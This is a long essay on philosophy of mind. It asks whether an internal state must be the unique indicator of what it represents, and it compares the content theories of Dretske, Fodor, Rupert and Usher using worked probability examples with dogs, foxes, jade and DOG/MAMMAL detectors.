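# Whether an Internal Representation Must Be the Unique Indicator of What It Represents

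## What an indicator is, and four meanings of "unique"

Since the late 1970s, philosophers have worked on causal and informational theories of content to explain how a physical state inside a head can be about something outside it. In these theories, the state is about whatever it has the right causal or statistical connection with. On this view, a burst of firing in the visual cortex represents a vertical edge because vertical edges cause it, and its occurrence is therefore a sign that an edge is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* begins the recent history with a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe.

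Some of these theories also require the connection to be unique. Critics reply that a brain usually has several states that respond to the same thing, so none of them is the unique sign of that thing. How serious this objection is depends on what "unique" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### Vehicle and content

Every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content when there is a condition under which it represents things accurately. On a road map, for example, a blue line is a vehicle, and its content is that a river runs along a certain course. The line is accurate if the river does run there, and inaccurate if the surveyor placed the river in the wrong valley.

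In a brain, the vehicle might be a raised firing rate in one cell or a pattern of activity across thousands of cells, and the content might be that there is a vertical edge slightly left of centre. In an artificial neural network, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. People who study such networks often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" shifts between a property of the picture and the detector inside the network that responds to it. This usually does little harm, but it matters here because "only one feature" could mean one property in the world or one state in the system.

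### Indication

Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. These meanings hold because fires cause smoke and years of growth cause rings, not because anyone agreed on them. Stampe used a photograph to show why causation looked like a better basis for meaning than resemblance. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is not a photograph of Trudy, apparently because Judy was the one in front of the camera. Causal theorists hope to say something similar about a cell that fires at edges.

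An indicator, or detector, is an internal state whose occurrence makes the presence of some property more probable because the property tends to cause the state. If R is the state and S is the presence of the property, then R indicates S when the probability of S given R, P(S|R), is higher than the overall probability of S, P(S), and causation underlies the difference. The causal condition rules out coincidences. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) imagines that one person happens to dial a number whenever some stranger dials another. However long the coincidence lasts, the ringing of the phone the stranger calls carries no information about the first caller. For the same reason, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be just as warm.

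The forward probability, P(R|S), is how often the state occurs when the property is present. The backward probability, P(S|R), is how often the property is present when the state occurs. The two can differ greatly. If a smoke alarm goes off for every fire, but goes off far more often for toast, its forward probability for fire is 1 and its backward probability is close to 0.

### Why indication cannot be false, and representation must be able to be

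Indication, in its strict sense, cannot be mistaken. The philosopher Paul Grice held that if a patient's spots mean measles, then the patient has measles; if she does not, the spots never meant measles. He contrasted this with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, add a distracted driver who gives three rings on a nearly empty bus. Those rings are wrong, but they still mean that the bus is full.

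Dretske built the strict sense into his definition of information. A signal R carries the information that S only if P(S|R) = 1, given the background conditions, so a fuel gauge cannot carry the information that there is petrol in the tank unless there is. But he also thinks of beliefs as internal representations, which he accepts must be able to be wrong. Any theory of representation has to account for cases in which someone mistakes a large rat for a cat on a dark night, so that the person's "cat" state occurs when there is no cat.

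Loosening the standard does little to explain how a signal can carry a false message. Scarantino and Piccinini hold that a signal can carry information about something merely by raising its probability. On this account, a doorbell's ring carries information about a visitor even though children sometimes ring and run away. But the information is only that a visitor is *probably* at the door, which is true even when a prank ring misleads whoever answers it.

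Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, think the worry is easy to answer. If a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with, the belief can occur when its content is false, because a positive correlation need not be perfect. They are right about that, but any state is positively correlated with a great many things, and whether it is in error on a given occasion depends on which of them is its content. As Egan points out, a theory that cannot specify exactly when a state is accurate cannot support the claim that the state is sometimes inaccurate.

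### The disjunction problem

Suppose a certain state occurs in an animal's brain when it sees a dog and sometimes, at a distance or in bad light, when it sees a fox. A theory of content has to explain why the state means dog, which makes the fox case an error, rather than dog-or-fox, which makes the animal right both times. This is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. It also arises for causes that don't look like dogs, since a dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode could set off the same state. In the chapter *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins shows that any reason a simple causal theorist has for calling something an error is a better reason for describing the content differently, so that it no longer counts as an error.

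Correlation does little to settle what a state represents, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in every 100 moments a dog is in view for 20, a fox for 20 and neither for 60. The state occurs at 18 of the dog moments, 6 of the fox moments and none of the rest. A dog is therefore present at 18 of the state's 24 occurrences, so the state raises the probability of a dog from 0.20 to 0.75. It also raises the probability of a fox from 0.20 to 0.25, and of a dog or a fox from 0.40 to 1. The state is positively correlated with all three, but only dog-or-fox passes Dretske's strict test, and if that is what the state represents, the animal never makes a mistake.

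The same problem arises in artificial networks. *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, describes an activation pattern that responds to horses and also to cows at night. The pattern could be a horse detector that sometimes errs or a flawless detector of horses-or-cows-at-night, and its correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

### Four conditions

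One way out is to give a single cause special standing, as the only cause of the state or the strongest. But "unique" can also apply on the other side of the relation, to a single detector among several. Let R be the vehicle and S the property that it is a candidate to represent, and let R′ and S′ be any rival vehicle and any rival property. The possibilities are then:

- Sole cause: nothing but the property ever causes the vehicle. P(R|not-S) = 0.
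- Best cause: of all the things that cause the vehicle, the property causes it most reliably. P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every S′.
- Sole detector: no other vehicle in the system indicates the property. P(S|R′) ≤ P(S) for every R′.
- Best detector: of all the vehicles in the system, this one indicates the property most strongly. P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every R′.

All four meanings presuppose that R indicates S. A sole detector is then automatically the best one. A sole cause is also the best cause, if we ignore narrower versions of the same property, such as being a dog in good light.

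According to what Fodor called the crude causal theory, as Cummins quotes it, "all and only" instances of a property cause the symbol for it. The "only" is the sole-cause condition. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the two "best" conditions as a pair of inequalities and find both in recent informational theories. Marius Usher's *A statistical referential theory of content* gives the idea behind the best-cause condition, which is that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, regardless of what actually caused it on a given occasion.

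To illustrate the best-detector condition, Artiga and Sebastián imagine one population of neurons, DOG, that responds to dogs and another, MAMMAL, that responds to all mammals. MAMMAL may well fire more readily at dogs than at anything else in the environment, which would make dogs its best cause. But a dog is more likely to be present when DOG fires than when MAMMAL does, so under the best-detector condition MAMMAL does not represent dogs.

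Two properties and two detectors are enough to distinguish the conditions. The moments are the same as before, 20 with a dog, 20 with a fox and 60 with neither, and detectors A and B never fire in the last 60. Each row below describes a different brain, and the verdicts are about A as a representation of dogs.

| Brain | A fires at dogs / foxes | B fires at dogs / foxes | P(dog given A) | P(dog given B) | Sole cause | Best cause | Sole detector | Best detector |
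|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |

Only A changes across brains 1 to 3. In brain 2, foxes also cause A, so dogs are no longer its only cause. In brain 3, foxes are a better cause of A than dogs, so dogs are no longer its best cause either. A is still the sole detector of dogs in all three brains, because B does not indicate dogs. In brains 4 and 5, only dogs cause A, as in brain 1, and B changes instead. In brain 4, B also indicates dogs, so A is no longer the sole detector. In brain 5, B indicates dogs just as well as A does, so there is no best detector either.

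This independence is limited in one direction only. A second detector cannot affect the cause conditions, since no other detector appears in their formulas. But a second cause can make a vehicle lose its place as best detector if a rival detector already exists. If A and B both fire at 90% of dogs, but A fires at 30% of foxes and B at 10%, then a dog is present for 75% of A's firings and 90% of B's, so B is the better detector. Backward probabilities also depend on how common each animal is. If brain 2 is in a place with 5 dog moments and 35 fox moments in every 100, A responds to each animal exactly as before, but a dog is present for only 30% of its firings.

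### Which conditions the objection threatens

Several states in one brain usually indicate the same property. If only the unique indicator of a property can represent it, then at most one of those states represents it, and none does when they indicate it equally well. But surely more than one of them can represent it, so a state need not be the unique indicator of a property to represent it.

In Artiga and Sebastián's example, a person both sees and hears a moving object, so a network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex carry information about the same path. One property then has two vehicles, as in brains 4 and 5, which is a problem for the sole-detector and best-detector conditions but not for the other two. A theorist who holds that the path is the only cause of the visual state, or its most reliable cause, can say the same of the auditory state without contradiction.

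They treat colour vision as a separate difficulty. Two colours with different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the eye's three kinds of cone cell in the same way and so produce the same state in the visual cortex. One vehicle then has two causes, which is awkward for anyone who wants a single cause for each vehicle but has no bearing on how many vehicles respond to either colour.

Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* names the two situations. The Represented-Disjunction Problem, which Fodor set out to solve, arises when horses and cows both cause the symbol "horse". The Representer-Disjunction Problem, which Mariano thinks Fodor largely overlooked, arises when horses cause both the symbol "horse" and the symbol "cow". Mariano finds it intolerable for both symbols to mean horse, and concludes that a theory needs a principled way of choosing between them. Artiga and Sebastián conclude nearly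 the opposite. They hold that two states often have the same content, and that a theory that rules this out has a problem.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. "Horse" and "cow" already differ in meaning, so a theory that gave them the same meaning would lose a distinction it was meant to explain. But nobody starts out convinced that the visual and auditory states must be about different paths.

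Neuroscientists' own criteria fall on the cause side. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists four. A neural response should change with the feature it represents (sensitivity), even when the experimenter controls for a rival feature (specificity). It should not change with an unrelated feature while the represented one stays the same (invariance), and it should affect behaviour (functionality). For example, uncertainty about an image's orientation depends on the image's contrast. A response that only followed contrast could be mistaken for a signal of uncertainty, so the test is whether the response follows uncertainty when contrast is fixed.

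*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) restates the first three criteria in information-theoretic terms, as relations between a response and the features that might drive it. Specificity and invariance are similar to the sole-cause condition because they compare the represented feature with other features that might drive the response, but they come in degrees. None of the four criteria compares the response with other responses in the same brain, so a second population of cells carrying the same signal would not count against the first.

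## How causal theories choose one cause for each detector

To solve the disjunction problem, a causal theorist needs a rule for choosing among a state's causes. Fred Dretske's 1981 rule comes close to the sole-cause condition, and Robert Rupert's 1999 rule is a version of the best-cause condition. Jerry Fodor developed a rule between those years that fits neither condition.

### Dretske: a conditional probability of 1

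Dretske gives three reasons for requiring that P(S|R) be 1 for a signal R to carry the information that S. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that it is both, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Second, information could disappear along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, even though each link meets the threshold. That loss would violate Dretske's xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Third, information should be good enough for knowledge, and knowing that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones isn't enough to know that it is red.

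If P(S|R) is 1, then R never occurs without S, so P(R|not-S) is 0. This is the formula for the sole-cause condition, but Dretske's requirement differs from it in two ways. First, he calculates probabilities only within "channel conditions", the stable background that people take for granted when they read an instrument. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or someone could tamper with the meter, but Dretske sets the probability of such things at 0. R may therefore have other possible causes, as long as they lie outside the channel conditions.

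Second, the formula concerns what is present when R occurs, and laws of nature can guarantee that several properties are present together. Any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. Dretske accepts that a signal carries many pieces of information. He gets a single content by taking the most specific piece, which Cummins, in the chapter after *Covariance II*, describes as the one nested in no other piece the same state carries.

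None of this allows a state to misrepresent its cause. Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation* that, on this theory, a state carries information about the smallest set of possibilities that its occurrence guarantees. For the animal whose state occurs at 18 of 20 moments when a dog is present and 6 of 20 when a fox is present, that set is still dog-or-fox, so the state is accurate even when a fox causes it.

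One of Dretske's own examples counts against putting foxes outside the channel conditions, along with the prankster. Someone watches Jimmy walk in and concludes that he is home. If Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who might have walked in instead, Dretske denies that the observer knows this, even if Johnny is hardly ever back that early. Foxes that live in the same woods as the animal are at least as relevant a possibility as Johnny.

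Dretske's solution is to let training determine what a structure represents. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and gives feedback, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The structure then has the role of carrying that information, and keeps this role even when it fails to perform it. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has misrepresented the aeroplane. So P(S|R) = 1 has to hold during the learning period but not afterwards.

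Fodor, in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". He argues that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it, and that an innate representation could never be false on this account, because it was never learned. His main objection is that training links the state to everything that would have set it off, including things the animal never met. Suppose the animal meets only dogs during training, and the state occurs only in response to them. The day after training ends, a fox sets off the state. Presumably a fox would have done so the day before as well, so training linked the state to dog-or-fox all along, and the animal is right about the fox.

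Dretske can't easily reply that only actual encounters count. As Fodor reads him, someone who learns the concept of water purely from XYZ, an imaginary substance that passes for water, on a planet that also has H2O, ends up with the concept H2O-or-XYZ. That result depends on encounters with H2O that never took place. Dretske could add that the teacher would have corrected the response to a fox, but then the content would depend on the teacher's intentions. Those intentions are themselves about something, so a theory meant to explain aboutness in physical terms can't take them for granted.

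The objection is weaker when the training includes foxes, and Dretske does have the child see things that are not birds. But no training covers every look-alike, and the problem returns for each one left out. Dretske's 1988 account, which relies on reinforcement instead of a teacher, belongs with theories of function.

### Fodor: the cause that the others depend on

Fodor gave up on perfect correlation, even for a limited period. His idea, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and *A Theory of Content* (1990), is that some causes of a state work only because another cause does, and that this other cause is what the state represents. In the 1990 version, as Mariano sets it out, a symbol R means S if:

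1. It is a law that Ss cause R.
2. Ss actually do cause R on some occasions.
3. If anything else actually causes R, that link depends asymmetrically on the link from Ss to R. Without the S link the other link would not exist, but the S link would exist without the other.
4. Something other than an S actually does cause R on some occasions.

Fodor also requires the dependence in clause 3 to hold at a single time, so purely historical dependence doesn't count. This excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, where a bell causes salivation only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean food.

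Foxes set off the animal's state because they look like dogs. If looking like a dog no longer affected the state, neither dogs nor foxes would cause it. If the animal learned to tell the two apart, dogs would still cause the state but foxes would not. The link between foxes and the state therefore depends on the link between dogs and the state, and not the other way round, so the state means dog and the animal is mistaken when a fox sets it off.

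Fodor's theory does not use firing rates to decide what a detector represents. Suppose a detector fires at 60% of dogs and 90% of foxes, and the two animals are equally common. Foxes are then both its most reliable and its most frequent cause, but it could still mean dog, provided that foxes affect it only through their resemblance to dogs. Asymmetric dependence therefore picks out one basic cause, on which any number of other causes may depend. This is not a best-cause condition, and it is not a sole-cause condition either, because clause 4 fails if only dogs ever cause the state.

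Cummins doubts that a single test picks out the basic cause. His example is mice and shrews, but the argument also applies to dogs and foxes. The animal causes the symbol by way of a doggy look, so the causal chain can break before or after the look. If it breaks after the look, neither dogs nor foxes cause the symbol. If it breaks before the look because one species changes in appearance, only that species stops causing the symbol. Fodor gets his asymmetry by breaking the dog link after the look and the fox link before it. If both links break in the same place, either they fail together or each can survive without the other. Cummins admits that this isn't a refutation, since Fodor could write the two kinds of break into the definition. But he finds it hard to believe that a state means mouse *because* of something so contrived.

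The asymmetry itself is also hard to explain, because it is unclear why foxes should be able to produce a certain neurochemical event only because dogs can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the obvious answer, that the event means dog and the animal mistakes the fox for a dog, relies on the meaning that the dependence was meant to explain.

Microelectrodes are a harder case for Fodor's theory than foxes. A current in the right place produces the state directly, whatever dogs look like, so it would still produce the state even if dogs no longer did, and clause 3 fails. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. Since almost any brain event can be stimulated artificially, the theory might apply to almost nothing. The word "actually" in clause 3 gives Fodor some protection, because most brains never have an electrode in them. But it would still be odd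 if stimulating a state once in a laboratory could disqualify it when it had previously met every clause.

Jade poses a problem for the theory because the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once had no chemical means of telling apart. At that time, anything that stopped jadeite from triggering a person's "jade" symbol would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because this dependence is symmetric, the theory implies that the symbol means neither mineral. The symbol doesn't qualify as meaning jade either, because breaking the jade link would break both mineral links, and breaking either mineral link would break the jade link. The theory therefore assigns the symbol no content, although "jade" is surely the right answer.

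### Rupert: the most efficient cause

*The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) uses relative frequency to decide what a mental term refers to. The term refers to the members of the natural kind whose members cause it more efficiently than those of any other. A kind's efficiency is the fraction of times its members triggered this term, out of all the times they triggered any mental term in the thinker. The theory covers only simple terms for natural kinds, the kinds that the natural sciences recognise, and only when the thinker has no prior intentions about what the term refers to.

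The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the theory with a log of one creature's encounters with three kinds of thing, each of which triggers at least one of the creature's five terms. For the first term, "X1", the log comes to this:

| Kind | Encounters | Encounters that trigger "X1" | Success rate | Share of all "X1" triggerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.375 |
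| K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

"X1" means K2, because K2 triggers it every time. K1 triggers it more often in total, but only because the creature meets K1 more often. K2 therefore has the higher forward probability (the success rate), while K1 has the higher backward probability (the last column). Rupert makes the same point about horses. Perhaps only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts come from horses, since most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse triggers any term in that person, the term is "horse" probably more than 99% of the time.

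This is the best-cause condition, except that a horse that goes by without triggering any term doesn't count against the success rate. Even a low rate, such as 0.1, is enough if it is significantly higher than the rate for every other kind.

Dogs have a success rate of 0.9 for the animal's state and foxes 0.3, assuming that every dog and fox triggers some term or other, so the state means dog. But the class containing only the 18 dogs and 6 foxes that triggered the state has a higher success rate, 24 out of 24. Rupert excludes such classes by admitting only natural kinds. No science has laws about the class of solid objects that have shattered a windscreen, for example, and he thinks the same is true of horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. He also argues that psychologists explain behaviour better if they assume that natural-kind terms refer to single kinds. The theory depends heavily on this restriction,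 because being the best cause settles the content only after the candidates have been chosen.

Microelectrodes are not much of a problem for this theory, because the log contains only actual encounters and an electrode is probably not a natural kind. The two minerals called jade are nearly tied, and an amendment for near-ties allows the term to cover both. The encyclopedia gives a harder case, the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" A small child may think of pigs every time someone asks it, yet often fail to recognise an actual pig. If questions are a linguistic natural kind, as the encyclopedia supposes, the theory implies that the child's term "pig" refers to the question.

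### How many detectors can share a cause

Each of the three theories has a rule for finding a single content for a given state, but none of the rules prevents two states from having the same content, much as a person has only one biological mother but may share her with siblings.

If two detectors, A and B, both fire at 90% of dogs and at nothing else, then on Dretske's theory both carry the information that a dog is present, because P(dog|A) and P(dog|B) are both 1. A teacher could also have trained both in the same lessons. Which piece of A's information is the most specific depends only on what else A carries, not on B. By the xerox principle, information that travels always has several carriers. If a bell's ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, the sound that reaches a listener's ear carries it too.

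Suppose A and B run on separate pathways from the eye, and foxes occasionally set off both. Dogs cause A by law, and sometimes actually do. Foxes sometimes cause A too, but only because dogs do. A therefore meets all four of Fodor's clauses, and B meets them in the same way. Clause 3 compares dogs with the other causes of A and places no condition on the other effects of dogs.

The result is less clear if the detectors are wired in series, since A's firing then causes B to fire. If B would still respond to A after dogs had lost their effect on A, the link from A to B doesn't depend on the link from dogs to B, and clause 3 fails for B. This difficulty doesn't come from having two detectors, since the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it for a single symbol that dogs can cause only through a pattern on the retina. Fodor's clauses then pick out the pattern instead of the dog.

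Mariano noticed that nothing in Fodor's clauses favors one symbol over another, and tried out an extra clause, never part of Fodor's theory, that would. It mirrors clause 3. If horses cause any symbol other than "horse", that link must depend asymmetrically on the link from horses to "horse". This condition would give one vehicle a privileged position, but Mariano shows why it fails. Suppose that Mary develops a neurological disease and can no longer produce "horse" in speech, in writing or in her brain. Horses may still cause her to produce "cow", so that link never depended on the link from horses to "horse". Separate pathways in a brain would fail the test for the same reason, since each can work without the other.

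Rupert says in a footnote that if a horse triggers several terms at once, the encounter counts as a success for each of them, and none lowers the success rate of another. Suppose the creature in the log also had a term "X6", which K2 triggered in 3 of 3 encounters, K1 in 2 of 6 and K3 in none. K2 would then be the most efficient cause of both "X1" and "X6", so both terms would refer to it.

Two terms can refer to the same kind even if each encounter with it triggers only one of them. If half of encounters with K2 triggered "X1" and the other half triggered "X6", K2's success rate for each term would be 0.5. Both terms would still refer to K2 as long as K1 and K3 had clearly lower success rates.

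### Sufficient conditions and necessary ones

Saying that a theory of meaning "requires" something treats it as a necessary condition, one that everything with the meaning must satisfy. But most causal theorists have offered only sufficient conditions, which guarantee the meaning but leave open whether something could have it without satisfying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point against the philosopher Todd Buras, who argued in 2009 that some thoughts are not about their causes, because some thoughts are about themselves and nothing causes itself. Buras took Stampe, Dretske and Fodor to hold that a symbol means something *only if* that thing causes it, but the passages he relies on, from Stampe's 1977 paper, Fodor's 1987 book and Dretske's 1988 book, give sufficient conditions.

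They had good reason to offer only a sufficient condition for content. The addition function is an abstract object and causes nothing, and there are no unicorns to cause thoughts of unicorns. If content required causation, nobody could think about either, at least not with a simple symbol. A sufficient condition allows these thoughts to get their content in some other way.

In 1984 Fodor set the goal as a statement of the form "R represents S" is true *if and only if* some physical condition holds, but by 1987 he was writing that a reliable correlation is "sufficient" for a symbol to express a property. The crude causal theory, as Cummins quotes it, also begins with "if", although its "all and only" contains the sole-cause condition. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* (1991) uses the same form for the root idea of all informational theories, that a symbol expresses a property *if* it is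 a law that instances of the property cause the symbol. Critics who take this wording seriously have to argue that a state could satisfy the condition and still lack the meaning, as *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* does against Fodor.

Dretske's P(S|R) = 1 is a necessary condition for carrying information, but not for representing. The child's "bird" structure represents an aeroplane as a bird without carrying the information that a bird is there. Rupert's principle is an "if and only if", so in the cases it covers, a term must stand in the best-cause relation to whatever it refers to. It is therefore fair to say that Rupert "requires" something, as long as the requirement is a condition on causes.

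None of these three causal theories requires a unique indicator. The strongest evidence for this in Fodor's case is that none of his clauses excludes a second detector. It is a weaker defence to say that he offers only a sufficient condition, because a sufficient condition that hardly any brain state satisfies doesn't explain much, as the electrodes showed. If one of his clauses had excluded second detectors, redundancy in the brain would have been a serious problem for him despite that defence. All three theorists did want each vehicle to have a single content, so it is fair to require this of their theories. Their difficulties with foxes, jade and questions about pigs all come from trying to meet that requirement.

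The charge may come partly from reversing a phrase of Fodor's. He wrote in 1984 that causal theorists interpret a symbol as representing "what it correlates with best", where the comparison is among several properties that one symbol might represent. This is easily confused with the claim that a property's representation is whichever symbol correlates with it best, where the comparison is among several symbols that might represent one property. Stampe, Dretske, Fodor and Rupert did not make the second claim.

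## Theories on which only the best detector represents

Unlike Dretske, Fodor and Rupert, Marius Usher compares a state with other states in the same brain. As Artiga and Sebastián describe the theory in Usher's *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001), a state represents a property only if no other property causes the state more reliably and no other state is a better sign of the property. A state can therefore fail to represent dogs just because the same brain contains a better dog detector.

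Usher's abstract mentions only the comparison between causes. But *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) also explains how to go about "contrasting different mental states for one object", so the comparison between detectors is Usher's own, not something critics have read into the theory.

### Two inequalities from one measure

Usher derives both conditions from mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that Claude Shannon's theory of communication made standard. For a single state R and a single property S, the pointwise version of the measure is

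MI(R; S) = log [ P(R and S) / (P(R) × P(S)) ]

The value is zero if R and S are independent, positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Since P(R and S) equals both P(R|S) × P(S) and P(S|R) × P(R), there are two other ways to write it:

MI(R; S) = log [ P(R|S) / P(R) ] = log [ P(S|R) / P(S) ]

To find out which property R matches best, keep R fixed and compare S with a rival property S′. Property S wins if P(R|S) / P(R) is greater than P(R|S′) / P(R). The logarithm makes no difference, because it never changes which of two numbers is larger. P(R) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the best-cause condition:

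P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other property S′

To find out which state matches S best, keep S fixed and compare R with a rival state R′. This time P(S) cancels, which leaves the best-detector condition:

P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other state R′

Usher also requires S to be a cause of R.

The choice of probability matters for each comparison. Using backward probabilities to decide between properties would favor common properties simply because they are common. If forward probabilities decided between states, no state could be a better detector of anything than one that was always on.

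### How the theory allows error

Usher's example is a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10,000 moments a predator is nearby for 100 and something harmless rustles in the grass for 2,000. The animal's alarm state occurs at 95% of the predator moments, 20% of the rustles and at no other time. That makes 95 true alarms and 400 false ones, so about four in five alarms are false. A predator is still more likely than a rustle to trigger the alarm state (0.95 against 0.20), so the state means that a predator is near, as long as no other state in the animal is a better sign of predators.

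Errors are possible because a state's content depends on probabilities over many occasions, not on what caused the state this time. Usher regards such errors as a normal result of sorting things into categories with a noisy brain, whereas theories that define content by biological function usually treat them as malfunctions.

Some errors remain impossible, however, because a state cannot represent bees if something else triggers it more reliably than bees do. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators leave it alone. Suppose the state that keeps a predator away occurs in 60% of encounters with either insect, so that bees are no better a cause than droneflies. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, droneflies would become the better cause, and the state could no longer mean bee. But if it meant dronefly,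 it would be hard to see why the predator avoids a harmless meal. Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result for a female animal whose mating signal responds best to males of another species. Artiga and Sebastián reply that her behaviour would be just as hard to explain.

They also object that the theory makes content depend too much on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. This objection fails as it stands. The number of bees doesn't affect how reliably a bee sets off the state. Fewer bees would lower the probability that a bee is present when a given state occurs, but this would happen for every state, so their ranking as bee detectors would stay the same.

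The ranking can change if something other than what the detectors are meant to detect becomes rarer or more common. Suppose detectors A and B both fire at 90% of dogs. A also fires at 30% of foxes but no wolves, while B fires at 10% of foxes and 30% of wolves. If every 100 moments include 20 with a fox and 5 with a wolf, A averages 6 false alarms and B averages 3.5, so B is the better detector of dogs. If there are 5 fox moments and 20 wolf moments instead, A averages 1.5 false alarms and B averages 6.5. On Usher's theory, A then represents dogs and B no longer does, although neither the dogs nor the detectors have changed.

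Usher accepts that contents can change over time. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues (2001) in which some cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex changed their responses when the monkeys had to learn new categories. In his description, cells that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs, and he thinks their content changed too. That is plausible because the cells themselves had changed, but it is much less plausible that B loses its content because the number of wolves increases.

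### DOG and MAMMAL

Putting numbers on Artiga and Sebastián's DOG and MAMMAL populations shows what the comparison between detectors achieves and what it costs. Suppose that a dog is in view at 10% of moments, another mammal at 20% and neither at 70%, and that the populations fire with these probabilities:

| | Dog | Other mammal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| MAMMAL | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

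Dogs are the best cause of firing in both populations, and they set off MAMMAL more reliably than DOG. But DOG fires at 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.107 of all moments and fires with a dog present at 0.08 of all moments, so P(dog|DOG) is about 0.75. MAMMAL fires at 0.289 of all moments and fires with a dog present at 0.095, so P(dog|MAMMAL) is about 0.33. The best-detector condition therefore prevents MAMMAL from meaning dog, which is the right result.

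Unfortunately, it doesn't follow that MAMMAL means mammal. The population fires at 0.275 / 0.3 = 0.917 of the moments when any mammal is in view, which is less than its 0.95 for dogs. Mammals are therefore not its best cause. The pointwise mutual information, in bits, shows where this leaves each population:

| | DOG | MAMMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.90 | 1.72 |
| Other mammal | −0.10 | 1.64 |
| Any mammal | 1.64 | 1.67 |

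For a population to represent a property, the value for that pair must be the highest in both its row and its column. The value for DOG and dogs meets this condition. MAMMAL's highest value is for dogs, but DOG's value for dogs is higher. MAMMAL has a slightly higher value for mammals than DOG does, but its value for dogs is higher still, so MAMMAL represents nothing.

Whatever the numbers are, a general property can never be a better cause than all of its subtypes. The probability that MAMMAL fires at a mammal is an average of its probabilities for dogs and for other mammals, weighted by how common they are, and an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it. DOG would have the same problem if the candidates included dogs in daylight. If half the dogs appear in daylight, and DOG fires at 90% of those and 70% of the rest, it fires at 80% of dogs overall, so dogs in daylight are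 a better cause than dogs in general.

The theory therefore needs a restricted list of candidates. In the 2004 paper, Usher writes that when a cell for some kind fires, that kind is more likely to be present than any other kind "known by the network". This may exclude dogs in daylight, but it doesn't solve the problem for MAMMAL, because dogs are presumably "known by" a network that has a dog detector. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't help either, since dogs and mammals are both natural kinds.

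No single list works for both populations, because DOG can represent dogs only if the list includes dogs, and including them prevents MAMMAL from representing mammals. If the list contains just mammals and non-mammals, MAMMAL represents mammals but DOG represents nothing, because MAMMAL is the better detector of mammals (P(mammal|MAMMAL) is 0.952 and P(mammal|DOG) is 0.935). Each population would need its own list, and it is hard to see how to choose the lists without already knowing which population represents dogs and which represents mammals.

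A theory could also treat near-ties as ties, as Rupert does for jade. A tolerance of 0.05 would let mammals count as a best cause of MAMMAL. But this works only if the population responds almost equally to every kind of mammal. Artiga and Sebastián add that a tolerance cannot distinguish a state that represents two things from a state that represents one thing but is regularly triggered by another, such as the predator's state for bees.

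### Eliasmith's two perspectives

Chris Eliasmith developed a similar theory in a 2000 dissertation. In *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, Eliasmith (2005) begins by criticizing the usual method in neuroscience. Most neuroscientists show an animal a known stimulus and record how a neuron responds, which gives them the forward probability of the response given the stimulus, p(r|s). Eliasmith calls this the observer's perspective. The animal doesn't know the stimulus in advance and must work out what is probably there from the activity of its own neurons alone, so its perspective is the backward probability of the stimulus given the response, p(s|r).

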